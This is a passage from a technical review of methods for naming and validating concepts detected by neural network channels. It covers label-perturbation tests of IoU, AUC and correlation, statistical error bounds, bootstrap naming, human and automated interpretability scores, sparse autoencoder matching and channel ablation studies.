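Oikarinen and colleagues treat the name as a prediction of when the channel will be active. Recall here is therefore the share of active inputs that contain the concept, and precision is the share of inputs with the concept on which the channel is active. Papers that treat the channel as a classifier swap the two terms.

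Recall gives "animal" a perfect score although the name is too broad, and precision gives "dog" and "cat" perfect scores although they are too narrow. Only IoU identifies "pet" as the best name. Someone who judges a name by looking at the channel's strongest images is measuring recall, so they cannot tell that the name is too broad.

### Removing and adding labels

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two tests. The missing-labels test changes each positive label to 0 with probability one half, which imitates a name that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds positive labels to randomly chosen inputs without the concept until there are about twice as many positive labels, which imitates a name that is too broad. If the original name was right, the score should fall in both tests.

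They scaled every metric to a range from 0 to 1 and counted the share of channels whose score fell by more than 0.001. A metric passes if this share exceeds 90 per cent in both tests, for real channels and for simulated ones that match their concept perfectly. The real channels came from eight settings with image and language models, and included output channels, hidden channels and linear probes. The table gives the shares for real channels:

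| Metric | Score fell with missing labels | Score fell with extra labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4 per cent | 99.9 per cent | Pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5 per cent | 99.3 per cent | Pass |
| AUPRC | 95.6 per cent | 99.5 per cent | Pass |
| F1 | 93.7 per cent | 99.8 per cent | Pass |
| IoU | 93.6 per cent | 99.8 per cent | Pass |
| Recall | 98.7 per cent | 0.0 per cent | Fail |
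| Precision | 45.7 per cent | 99.8 per cent | Fail |
| AUC, predicting activity | 95.0 per cent | 59.2 per cent | Fail |
| AUC, predicting the concept (INVERT) | 52.8 per cent | 100.0 per cent | Fail |
| Accuracy | 23.8 per cent | 70.4 per cent | Fail |

AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall. AUC appears twice because its value depends on whether the concept vector or the activation vector counts as the truth. INVERT measures whether images with the concept have higher activations than images without it, while the other version measures whether active images have higher concept values than inactive ones. INVERT's version therefore tends to tolerate names that are too narrow, and the other version tolerates names that are too broad.

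The evidence that IoU passes is weaker than the averages suggest. In the output layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, removing half the labels lowered IoU for only 57 per cent of the channels. For hidden channels, whose true concepts are unknown, Oikarinen and colleagues took the concept with the highest IoU as the correct one, so altering its labels was almost certain to lower IoU. The test on simulated channels avoids this circularity, and IoU passed it at every concept frequency.

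Random changes to the labels might also represent real naming mistakes poorly. To check this, Oikarinen and colleagues replaced the random labels with those of broader and narrower ImageNet categories. Scores on the five metrics that had passed still fell for more than 90 per cent of the channels, and both versions of AUC failed again.

### Why rare concepts cause failures

Suppose 100 of 10,000 images contain a wheel, and a channel has the value 1 on exactly these images and 0 on the others. The metrics then react to the two tests as follows:

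| Metric | Correct labels | 50 labels removed | 100 labels added |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.705 | 0.704 |
| Recall | 1 | 0.500 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.995 | 0.990 |
| AUC (INVERT) | 1 | 0.997 | 0.750 |

Accuracy hardly changes because 9,900 images have neither a wheel nor an active channel, and all of them count as correct. INVERT's AUC compares the 50 remaining wheel images with the 9,950 others, only 50 of which are active, so nearly every comparison is still correct. IoU excludes images where the label and the channel are both 0, so its fall does not depend on how rare the concept is.

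Removing half the labels would lower INVERT's AUC by 0.17 for a concept in half the images, but by only 0.0025 here and 0.0003 for a concept in one image in a thousand. So the failing metrics work reasonably well for common concepts, except for recall and precision. But many object parts appear in few images or cover few pixels, and sparse autoencoder latents are designed to be inactive on most inputs.

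A good metric can also fail because of the images chosen for the test. Correlation failed the extra-labels test when Oikarinen and colleagues computed it on 25 of the images that activated a channel most strongly and 25 random ones, as some studies of language models do to save labelling costs. The extra labels then lowered its score for only 60 per cent of the channels, because such a sample contains few of the inactive images that would show a name to be too broad.

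### The label tests applied to balanced IoU

Oikarinen and colleagues did not include balanced IoU, the mean of a concept's IoU and its background's IoU, so the following calculation is not theirs. Take a perfect channel for a concept that covers 1 per cent of the pixels. If half the labels are missing, the plain IoU is 0.5. The pixels outside both the mask and the labels make up 99 per cent of the total, and those outside at least one of them 99.5 per cent, so

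$$b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{0.5}{1} + \frac{99}{99.5}\right) = 0.747.$$

If the labels cover 2 per cent instead of 1, then

$$b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{98}{99}\right) = 0.745.$$

Both values are about 0.75, compared with 1 for the correct labels, and stay close to 0.75 for even rarer concepts, so balanced IoU would pass both tests for rare concepts. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on active and inactive inputs, would fall only to 0.995 with the extra labels. The contribution to AUiC would drop from 1 to about 0.49, nearly the same loss as for plain IoU.

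This calculation uses a channel that is either on or off. Losch and colleagues fit a separate threshold for each concept, which can hide a mistake when the activations vary. Suppose a channel has the value 1.0 on car wheels, 0.8 on bicycle wheels and 0 elsewhere. A threshold of 0.9 matches "car wheel" perfectly and a threshold of 0.5 matches "wheel" perfectly, so both names get a balanced IoU of 1. The missing-labels test cannot reveal this problem, because no threshold can separate a random half of the labels from the rest.

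### Channels with a known concept

In their second evaluation, Oikarinen and colleagues used channels whose concepts are known from training, such as the output channels of a classifier. They scored every pairing of a channel with a concept name and ranked the pairs by score. An AUPRC of 1 means all correct pairs rank above all incorrect ones, while guessing gives almost 0. They chose any thresholds using 5 per cent of the channels and tested on the rest.

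Correlation had the highest average score over ten settings (0.877), followed by cosine similarity (0.867) and AUPRC (0.841). F1 and IoU both scored 0.814. They must tie because $F_1 = 2\,\text{IoU}/(1+\text{IoU})$, so both rank the pairs in the same order. The version of AUC that INVERT uses scored 0.757, and the other version scored 0.765. Recall scored 0.672.

The averages conceal a reversal between settings:

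| Channels | Correlation | IoU | AUC (INVERT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classes, vision transformer | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.942 |
| The same with broader categories added | 0.940 | 0.876 | 0.812 |
| Places365 scenes, ResNet-18 | 0.969 | 0.964 | 0.893 |
| Bird attributes, concept bottleneck | 0.888 | 0.639 | 0.896 |
| Bird attributes, linear probe | 0.468 | 0.279 | 0.375 |
| Average of all ten settings | 0.877 | 0.814 | 0.757 |

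The concept bottleneck is a network that first predicts bird attributes, such as wing colour, and then uses them to identify the species. Each attribute occurs in at least 5 per cent of the images, whereas an ImageNet class occurs in only 0.1 per cent. INVERT's AUC did better than IoU on these common concepts, as expected if rarity causes most of AUC's difficulties. IoU's overall lead may not carry over to the channels of Losch and colleagues' supervised bottleneck, which resemble these attribute channels more closely than they resemble output classes.

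Cosine similarity has a high average score, but adding a constant to the activations can change it sharply. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation of the bird bottleneck, its score fell from 0.90 to 0.04, although the next layer of a network could cancel such a constant. Correlation did not change, because it subtracts the average first, and unlike IoU it needs no activation threshold. But all these channels were trained to match their concepts, and Oikarinen and colleagues caution that hidden channels may behave differently. They also tested whole images or words rather than pixels, so whether correlation beats IoU on pixels remains open.

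### The dispute over AUC and IoU

Bykov and colleagues, who developed INVERT, hold that AUC gives better labels than IoU. They labelled the same channels with both metrics in networks trained on Places365. In the last block of a ResNet18, the labels with the highest AUC had an average AUC of 0.90 and an average IoU of 0.006. The labels with the highest IoU had an average AUC of 0.84 and an average IoU of 0.058. One block earlier, the labels with the highest IoU had an average AUC of only 0.55, barely above chance. The two metrics thus often lead to different labels.

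Bykov and colleagues support AUC with examples. One channel matched "car" by IoU and "ocean" by AUC, and ocean scenes were among the images that activated it most, even though its IoU with "ocean" was zero. Another channel matched "nursery", "cradle" and "attic" by IoU, and "throne room", "apse" and "fur" by AUC. The AUC matches looked more like the images that activated that channel most.

Bykov and colleagues ranked the images by average activation, which AUC also uses. This favours AUC, so the examples are less decisive than they appear. A channel that is moderately active across a whole ocean scene can have a high average without any value in its top 0.5 per cent. Its IoU is then zero because of the fixed threshold, and a lower threshold could reveal the overlap.

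The threshold probably also helps explain why two studies of output channels disagree. In Bykov and colleagues' tests, INVERT, which uses AUC, named far more of a ResNet18's ImageNet classes correctly than Network Dissection, which uses IoU. In Oikarinen and colleagues' NeuronEval tests, IoU did better than AUC on ImageNet classes. Bykov and colleagues ran Network Dissection with its standard threshold and with masks made from bounding boxes, whereas Oikarinen and colleagues used image labels and tuned the threshold. The NeuronEval result is the fairer comparison of the metrics themselves, although it concerns a different network.

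The two groups agree more about AUC's main flaw than this suggests. Bykov and colleagues attribute INVERT's preference for narrow labels to the imbalance between the numbers of images with and without a concept, so they set a minimum frequency for concepts. Oikarinen and colleagues found that combining the two versions of AUC in a harmonic mean also helps, since each version detects mistakes the other misses. The combination passed both tests on simulated channels but fell just short of 90 per cent on the hidden channels of a ResNet-50.

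Imbalance alone is a poor reason to prefer AUPRC to AUC, although Oikarinen and colleagues also cite the common view that AUC suits imbalanced data badly and AUPRC suits it well. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove that AUPRC is not generally better for comparing models on imbalanced data, and show that it can favour improvements for groups in which positive labels are more frequent. Their argument concerns the choice between predictive models, so it does not change the fact that AUC reacts little to missing labels.

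*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026), which presents a newer labelling method, still uses AUC to measure how well a channel separates images generated for its label from random images. All the random images count as negatives, even those that happen to show the concept, so many labels are missing. AUC suits this test because, as used in INVERT, it hardly reacts to missing labels. For the same reason, it can't show that a name is too narrow, so the paper also usefully reports a correlation between activations and estimates of the concept's presence in real images.

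### How far a measured score can be from the true one

Even a good metric gives slightly different values on different images, and the highest of many scores is especially likely to be too high. Yan and colleagues derive limits on this error. Let $\hat{s}_c$ be the score of concept $c$ on the probing images and $s_c$ its score on the whole population of images from which they come. For a single concept, let $r(\delta)$ be an error that the measured score exceeds with a probability of at most $\delta$. For a list $C$ of $|C|$ concepts, allow each concept a risk of only $\delta/|C|$. The risks add up to at most $\delta$, so with a probability of at least $1-\delta$,

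$$|\hat{s}_c - s_c| \leq r\!\left(\frac{\delta}{|C|}\right) \quad \text{for every } c \in C.$$

The true score of the chosen concept is then at most $2r$ below that of the best concept, because the measured score may be up to $r$ too high for the chosen concept and up to $r$ too low for the best one.

For IoU, only the images in the union matter, meaning those that have the concept, activate the channel or both. IoU is the share of these images that do both. If $n_\cup$ is their number, Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed share can stray from the true one, gives the first formula below. The second applies to AUC with $n$ images, of which a share $\rho$ has the concept:

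$$r_{\text{IoU}}(\delta) = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\,n_\cup}}, \qquad r_{\text{AUC}}(\delta) = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\,\rho(1-\rho)\,n}}.$$

Take Broden's 1,197 concepts, 1,000 independent images in the union and 95 per cent confidence, so that $\delta = 0.05$. Then

$$r_{\text{IoU}} = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2 \times 1197/0.05)}{2 \times 1000}} = \sqrt{\frac{10.78}{2000}} \approx 0.07.$$

This possible error is larger than Network Dissection's cut-off of 0.04, so the guarantee does not rule out a true IoU of zero for a channel that only just counts as a detector. Lowering the possible error to 0.04 would take about 3,400 images in the union. Bau and colleagues kept every label with at least 10 images, so rare concepts contribute few images to the union, although it also includes images that activate the channel without showing the concept.

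The bound is deliberately cautious because it must hold for every possible IoU, and estimates of an IoU near zero vary less than estimates of one near one half. For a true IoU of 0.04, a rough calculation with the same allowance for 1,197 concepts gives a possible error of about 0.025. The bound therefore does not show that detectors just above the cut-off are accidental, but it does mean that the cut-off has no general statistical guarantee at this sample size. This adds to Freiesleben's complaint that nobody explained the cut-off.

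The length of the concept list has a modest effect on the possible error because it enters the formula through a logarithm. Ten times as many concepts would raise the possible error in the example from 0.073 to 0.081. Choosing the concept on one set of images and scoring it on another, as Fong and Vedaldi did for the best single channel, removes the list length from the formula and lowers the possible error to 0.043.

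Rarity matters much more for AUC. With INVERT's ImageNet data and list of concepts, the error for a single class can be as large as 0.33, so a measured AUC of 0.95 guarantees only that the true AUC is at least 0.62. In Yan and colleagues' simulations, too, AUC had larger errors than IoU only for the rare concept, and it had smaller errors for a concept in 5 per cent of the images. The probabilities they chose for the rare concept imply a true IoU of only 0.02, so a small absolute error in IoU is unsurprising and can still be large relative to the score.

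### Why pixels are not independent samples

The bound assumes independent samples. Yan and colleagues consider Network Dissection to meet this condition, which is reasonable for separately collected images but not for the pixels that Network Dissection counts. The 1,000 images in the example contain 10 million pixels if each measures 100×100. Using this number in the formula instead of 1,000 would shrink the possible error to 0.0007.

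This precision is illusory because the pixels are not independent. If one pixel belongs to a car, its neighbours usually do too, and they share the same lighting and background. Enlarging a coarse activation map also spreads each of its values over many pixels. A thousand pixels from one car therefore provide much less evidence about cars in general than one car pixel from each of a thousand photographs. Street scenes from the same city may not be fully independent either, since they share buildings, road markings and weather.

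The number of images is a more realistic sample size, but the formula then applies only approximately, because it treats each image as a single hit or miss, whereas pixel-level IoU gives more weight to images with large objects. For Cityscapes-Parts, with 100 images and 40 concepts, the formula gives a possible error of 0.19 even if every image is in the union. This is only a rough guide to the uncertainty of plain IoU on that dataset, and it applies to one channel, not a whole layer.

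### Sets of candidate names from resampled images

Yan and colleagues also measure how much a channel's name depends on the particular images. Their method, Bootstrap Explanation, works with any labelling method:

1. Draw as many images from the probing dataset as it contains, with replacement, so that some images appear several times and others not at all.
2. Find the channel's best name on this new dataset.
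3. Repeat both steps 100 times and count how often each name wins.
4. Starting with the most frequent name, add names to a set until they account for at least 95 of the 100 runs.

If "wheel" wins 70 runs, "car" 26 and "road" 4, the set contains "wheel" and "car". The procedure draws whole images, so it keeps neighbouring pixels together. It also takes little extra computation, because the network processes each image only once. In a test with CLIP-Dissect, 100 repetitions added about 30 per cent to the running time.

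The results differed greatly between networks:

| Network | Method | Runs won by the most frequent name | Names needed to cover 90 per cent of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Network Dissection | 79.2 per cent | 2.08 |
| ResNet-50 | CLIP-Dissect | 66.9 per cent | 3.11 |
| ViT-B/16 | Network Dissection | 91.3 per cent | 1.34 |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP-Dissect | 51.2 per cent | 5.93 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | Network Dissection | 27.8 per cent | 6.99 |
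| ConvNeXt-Base | CLIP-Dissect | 53.7 per cent | 5.61 |

Network Dissection gave the more stable names in the ResNet and the vision transformer, but by far the least stable in ConvNeXt. This fits the earlier finding that single channels have no special role at the output of a ConvNeXt block. If several concepts match a channel about equally badly, changing a few images is enough to change which one names it.

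Yan and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the probability that the set contains the right name. If the right name is missing, nearly all the runs must have chosen a wrong one, which is improbable when each run has only a small probability $p$ of error. The proof requires that the right name is on the list and that its true score exceeds every other score by some margin $\Delta$. The value of $p$ then follows from

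$$r\!\left(\frac{p}{|C|}\right) = \frac{\Delta}{2}.$$

For IoU with 1,197 concepts and 1,000 images in the union, an error probability of 1 per cent requires a margin of about 0.16. That is more than the average IoU of the best single concepts in Mu and Andreas's ResNet-18, so the guarantee at this level would not cover a typical channel in that network. The proof also treats the runs as independent, although they all draw on the same images. If a wrong name happens to score best on these images, it will also score best on most of the resampled datasets.

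If resampling the images gives a channel seven different names, that is a good reason not to use any one of them. Getting the same name every time shows that the choice does not depend on a few images, but the name can still be wrong if the list lacks the right one. For example, INVERT labelled one channel "African chameleon" before anyone added Chinese watermarks to the images, and that channel could have received the same name in every run.

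## Checks against people, edited images and switched-off channels

A name can score highest in every run on resampled images and still describe a channel badly, because overlap scores only measure how well activations match annotations. The most direct check is to show people what activates the channel and ask whether the name fits.

### Human ratings of Network Dissection

In 2017, Bau and colleagues checked channel labels against people's judgments, using an AlexNet trained on Places205. Crowd workers looked at 15 images per channel, with the most active regions highlighted, and said whether a phrase described most of the highlighted patches. The phrases were either descriptions that people had written for an earlier study or labels from Network Dissection. The percentages below cover only the channels whose human description the raters had confirmed. A second group of raters judged these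 descriptions again, which gives a rough measure of how much people agree.

| Layer | Human descriptions accepted | Network Dissection labels accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 per cent | 37 per cent |
| 2 | 76 per cent | 56 per cent |
| 3 | 83 per cent | 54 per cent |
| 4 | 82 per cent | 59 per cent |
| 5 (conv5) | 91 per cent | 71 per cent |

Bau and colleagues blame the poor result in the first layer on Broden, whose colours and textures matched only a minority of the channels there well. In conv5 the labels came much closer to the human descriptions. The 71 per cent excludes 62 of that layer's 256 channels, which had no confirmed description, so it amounts to about 138 channels, or 54 per cent of the layer.

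This design can expose a label that is wrong or too narrow, but not one that is too broad. Suppose a channel is active on car wheels and inactive on bicycle wheels. Its top 15 patches all show car wheels, so "car wheel", "wheel" and "vehicle part" each describe every patch. To see that "wheel" is too broad, raters would need a picture of a bicycle wheel, which the top 15 don't include. The raters also learn nothing about weaker activity, since they would see the same 15 patches even if the channel were moderately active on clocks.

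### Predicting which image activates a channel

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) asked people to predict which images activate a channel, without giving them a concept name. Participants saw nine photographs that strongly activated the channel and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more. Guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time. Another version replaced the 18 reference photographs with synthetic images optimised to activate the channel as much or as little as possible.

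The experiment covered 84 randomly chosen channels in each of nine networks, with answers from 30 people per channel. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and their training sets from about one million to 400 million images. People were right about 80 per cent of the time for every network, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. ConvNeXt and the vision transformer did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, the oldest network in the comparison. Zimmermann and colleagues had thought scale might help, because a larger network has room to give more features their own channels. The sample was large enough to detect differences of about 10 percentage points, so the study could have missed a small benefit of scale. The synthetic images helped people less than photographs in every network where the researchers tried them.

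The 80 per cent figure comes from an easy version of the task, in which the two new photographs were close to the most and least activating ones in all of ImageNet. For two ResNet-50 networks, Zimmermann and colleagues also tested less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of the channel's activations. Even this small change sharply reduced accuracy, and with synthetic reference images people did little better than guessing.

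People can thus pass the easy version with only a rough idea of the channel. If the top images for a wheel channel show streets and the bottom ones show the sea, a participant who thinks the channel detects streets will usually choose correctly. Showing inactive images improves on the 2017 ratings, but the top and bottom images differ too much to reveal that a participant's idea of the channel is too broad. The task also doesn't measure where in an image the channel responds, because it uses the average of each activation map.

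### Replacing the participants with a similarity model

Testing every channel of GoogLeNet in this way would cost about 25,000 dollars. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, therefore let DreamSim, a model trained to match human judgements of image similarity, take the participants' place. Let $f(q,e)$ be the similarity of a new image $q$ to a reference image $e$, and let $E^+$ and $E^-$ be the strongly and weakly activating reference images. The method first computes

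$$\Delta(q) = \operatorname*{mean}_{e \in E^+} f(q,e) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{e \in E^-} f(q,e),$$

which is high if $q$ looks more like the activating images. For a pair of new images, $q^+$ with high activation and $q^-$ with low activation, the estimated probability of a correct choice is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha\,(\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-))}}.$$

The constant $\alpha$ adjusts the confidence to match people's, and the researchers fitted it on 5 per cent of the channels that had human answers. The Machine Interpretability Score is the average of $p$ over 20 such pairs.

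The score correlated at 0.80 with human accuracy on individual channels. Because each channel had only about 30 answers, even a perfect score could reach just 0.82. Zimmermann and colleagues then ran the human experiment on channels that nobody had rated yet, using the 42 highest-scoring and the 42 lowest-scoring in each of two networks. As predicted, people did better than average on the high-scoring channels and worse than average on the low-scoring ones.

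The researchers then scored more than 70 million channels in 835 networks. The network averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest, and networks with higher averages tended to be less accurate on ImageNet (a correlation of about −0.5). Similarly, the average for a ResNet-50 rose to about 0.93 during the first pass through the training data, then fell as accuracy continued to improve. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that simple detectors of colours and shapes emerge first and later give way to more complex ones.

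This is some evidence that accuracy conflicts with making channels understandable to people. But the 835 networks also differ in architecture and training data, so the correlation does not show that making channels more predictable would lower accuracy. All of the networks are classifiers, so the result may not apply to segmentation.

The untrained ResNet-50 scored above chance, and its channels appeared to depend heavily on colour. This supports the earlier guess that an untrained network would have an AUiC above zero.

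### Predictable channels without a name

People may be able to predict which images activate a channel even when they cannot name what it detects. One of Mu and Andreas's channels responded to vertical rails in cradles, buses and fire escapes. People would easily spot this pattern in the reference images, although Broden has no label for it. A channel that responds to both wheels and dogs could be predictable too, because participants only have to notice that a new image resembles some of the reference images. High predictability therefore does not establish that a channel represents a single concept.

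The reverse can also happen. A channel may overlap well with "wheel" while the wheels take up a small part of each photograph, so that participants attend to the cars or the road. A name would help them here. Comparing predictions with and without the name would measure how much, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines a measure of this kind:

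$$\text{explanation utility} = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{explanation}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{no explanation}).$$

If people without reference images can only guess, an accuracy of 80 per cent corresponds to a utility of 0.30. The survey also recommends measuring whether people interpret an explanation the same way. Two participants can both predict a channel correctly while one thinks of "rails" and the other of "stripes".

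Automated measures have also become more specific. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* uses one score for how clearly a channel's example images share a theme and another for whether they show several distinct themes. A channel that responds to both wheels and dogs should do badly on the second score. The paper compares both scores with human perception in user studies, but the scores still depend on which example images represent the channel.

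### Matching a concept to a group of latents

Sparse autoencoders are meant to produce features that are easier to understand than channels. Human ratings in the 2025 work on residual replacement models showed such an advantage, but the Machine Interpretability Score showed no systematic advantage for two types of sparse autoencoder. Klotz and colleagues tested the latents of sparse autoencoders against annotations and edited images. They trained the autoencoders on the class tokens of two vision transformers, CLIP and DINOv2, with dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 latents. The annotations came from CUB, a set of bird photographs with 312 attributes such as "striped breast", and COCO, a set of everyday scenes with 80 kinds of object.

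Their procedure for matching a concept to a group of latents is called Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit (FBMP). It builds the group one latent at a time, choosing each to fit images of the concept that the group does not yet cover. A latent counts as active in an image if its value is above zero, and the group is active if any of its latents is. The search stops when adding another latent would not improve the group's $F_1$ score on the full annotations.

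Klotz and colleagues recommend choosing each latent with the $F_{0.5}$ score, which gives more weight to precision than $F_1$ does:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P R}{\beta^2 P + R},$$

where $P$ is precision, the share of the latent's active images that contain the concept, and $R$ is recall, the share of the concept's images on which the latent is active. Suppose ten images contain wheels and three latents are available:

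| Latent | Active on wheel images | Active on other images | $F_1$ | $F_{0.5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| B | 3 of the 4 that A misses | 1 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| C | 10 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.71 |

Choosing by $F_1$ selects C and then stops at 0.80, because C already covers every wheel and another latent could only add false alarms. Choosing by $F_{0.5}$ selects A and then B, which together reach 0.90. A later latent can fill the gaps left by an earlier one but cannot remove the earlier one's false alarms, so it helps to start with a precise latent.

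Klotz and colleagues usually limited each group to three latents, since larger groups brought little improvement. In one test that allowed up to 20, half of the bird attributes needed no more than five. Every type of autoencoder still scored well below linear classifiers trained on the labels, so the transformers' vectors contain attribute information that the matched latents do not isolate.

### Editing one attribute at a time

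A latent can match an annotation because it responds to something that usually appears alongside the concept. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues made pairs of images that differ in one attribute. For the first set, synCUB, an image generator changed one feature of a bird, such as replacing a plain breast with a spotted one, and kept the pose and background. Each pair in the second set, synCOCO, shows a scene with and without an object such as an umbrella. After checking the edits, the researchers kept 2,933 bird pairs and 2,534 scene pairs.

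They then compared the matched group $G$ before and after the edit. If $z_l$ is 1 when latent $l$ is active on the original image and 0 otherwise, and $\hat{z}_l$ is the same for the edited image, the response to one edit is

$$\delta = \max_{l \in G} \hat{z}_l - \max_{l \in G} z_l.$$

This is 1 if the group switches on, −1 if it switches off and 0 if nothing changes. The Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score (TAPAScore) subtracts the average response to removed attributes from the average response to added ones:

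$$\text{TAPAScore} = \overline{\delta}_{\text{add}} - \overline{\delta}_{\text{rem}}.$$

Suppose the group for "spotted breast" is active on 10 of 100 birds before they get spots and on 60 afterwards, while the groups for the old patterns drop from 80 to 50. The score is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. The maximum is 2 on synCUB but 1 on synCOCO, which has no added objects, so scores on the two sets are not directly comparable. A latent that weakens without reaching zero counts as unchanged.

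Faulty edits can also lower a score. In a blind check of synCUB pairs that had passed the automatic filter, reviewers rejected 10.7 per cent, so roughly one pair in ten may be faulty. People checked every pair in synCOCO. The edits sometimes affected groups for attributes that should have stayed the same. The average absolute change in these groups was 0.12 on synCOCO and 0.21 on synCUB. Klotz and colleagues consider these values low, but the synCUB figure means that about one unrelated group in five switched on or off.

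### Untrained and random controls

A score for learned concepts should fall if nothing has been learned. Klotz and colleagues therefore applied their two scores and three existing ones to trained autoencoders, to an untrained autoencoder and to random activations:

| Score | What it measures | Result of the control |
|---|---|---|
| Matching score | Fit between latents and annotations | Clear drop for untrained and random latents |
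| TAPAScore | Response to edited attributes | Near zero for both |
| MonoSemanticity score | Similarity of the images that activate a latent | Little change on either dataset |
| Feature Monosemanticity Score | How well a trained predictor can relate latents to attributes | Little change on CUB, a drop on COCO |
| CKNNA | Whether images that were neighbours before encoding remain neighbours | Higher for the untrained autoencoder than for trained ones |

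CKNNA's failure is unsurprising, because random weights can preserve much of the similarity between images without separating any concepts. CKNNA is therefore unsuitable as evidence that latents are nameable, though it may still serve its original purpose. The two monosemanticity scores rate individual latents, and Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that averaging them over a whole autoencoder goes beyond the scores' intended use. Passing the control is still a useful minimum requirement.

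### Why larger dictionaries can match better and respond worse

The four types of autoencoder differ in how they limit the number of active latents. TopK keeps a fixed number per image, and BatchTopK keeps a fixed number per batch of images. Matryoshka nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. With CLIP and the bird images, enlarging the dictionary had different effects on them:

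| Type | Match with annotations | Response to edits |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | Rises up to 2,048 latents | Peaks early, then falls sharply |
| BatchTopK | Peaks at 512 latents | Follows the match |
| Matryoshka | Peaks at 256 latents | Follows the match |
| JumpReLU | Dips at 256 latents, then rises up to 4,096 | Roughly stable for groups |

These matching scores are gains over an untrained autoencoder of the same size, so having more latents to choose from does not fully explain the rise for TopK. One of Klotz and colleagues' examples suggests another explanation. In a TopK dictionary of 2,048 latents, the top four images for the latent that best matched "sports ball" were all related to tennis, but one showed no visible ball.

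Suppose 100 images contain a ball, 90 of them tennis scenes, and another 10 tennis scenes have no ball. A small dictionary has a latent that is active on 70 of the ball images and nowhere else, which gives it an $F_1$ of 0.82 for "sports ball". If it switches off whenever someone removes the ball, its average response across the 100 ball images is −0.70. A larger dictionary has the same latent and also a tennis latent, which is active on all 100 tennis scenes. The tennis latent becomes the best match for "sports ball" because its $F_1$ is 0.90, but it stays on when someone removes the ball, because the court and the players are still there. The matching score rises by 0.08, while the average response goes from −0.70 to zero. Choosing by $F_{0.5}$ would keep the ball latent, which scores 0.92 against the tennis latent's 0.90. This may partly explain why, on the bird images, matching scores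 based on $F_{0.5}$ were the best predictors of the response to edits.

Splitting could have a similar effect. If a large dictionary has separate latents for spots on many kinds of bird, a group of three covers only some of them. Adding spots to another kind of bird may then activate a latent outside the group.

With DINOv2, larger dictionaries caused a much milder decline, and the Matryoshka autoencoders responded best to bird edits when their dictionaries were largest. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionaries, which is reasonable for CLIP but less well supported for other networks. They used class tokens, which have no location, so a segmentation network would need a stricter test, such as removing one wheel from a street scene and checking whether the wheel channel's activation falls at that spot.

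### Switching channels off

Editing an image shows what a channel responds to, but not whether that response affects the network's output. To test that, researchers switch the channel off (ablation), usually by setting its whole activation map to zero, and measure how the output changes.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used it to ask whether channels that respond mainly to one output class matter more than others. If $\mu_{\max}$ is a channel's average activation on its favourite class and $\mu_{-\max}$ its average on all the others, its class selectivity is

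$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}.$$

In a network for small photographs, the correlation between a channel's class selectivity and the damage from switching it off was −0.43, mainly because of the early layers. In a small network for handwritten digits, it was 0.10. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective channels may be misleading, but they noted that they had not tested selectivity for features. The difference between class and feature selectivity matters for concepts such as "wheel", because a channel that detects wheels perfectly and averages 0.9 on cars and 0.3 on the other classes has a class selectivity of only 0.5.

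Averaging over all classes can also hide a large effect on a few. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed a channel that responded to beds from an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. For more than half of the channels in conv5, removing the channel lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Picking the worst of 365 classes makes the damage look larger, since some classes will lose accuracy by chance. But chance does not explain all of the damage, because removing random directions from the same layer did less harm to the worst-affected class.

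Switching off channels with a higher concept IoU tended to reduce accuracy more on the worst-affected class and less overall. Concept IoU was less strongly linked to the drop in the worst-affected class than class selectivity was. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that concept channels contribute to many classes.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, removed groups of channels from the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 scene classifier. They used training images to rank the layer's 512 channels by how much each one mattered for telling ski resorts from other scenes, then used validation images to measure the effect of removing channels. The top four channels responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

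| Channels removed | Ski resort against other scenes | All 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4 per cent | 53.3 per cent |
| 4 most important | 64.0 per cent | not reported |
| 20 most important | 53.5 per cent | 52.6 per cent |
| 492 least important | 77.7 per cent | 2.1 per cent |
| Accuracy by guessing | 50 per cent | 0.27 per cent |

The same held for other scenes. Removing the 20 most important channels for a class reduced its accuracy to 53.0 per cent on average, close to chance. Channels that were among the top four for many classes also had higher IoU scores than channels that were important for one class or none. These networks therefore rely on some of their well-aligned channels.

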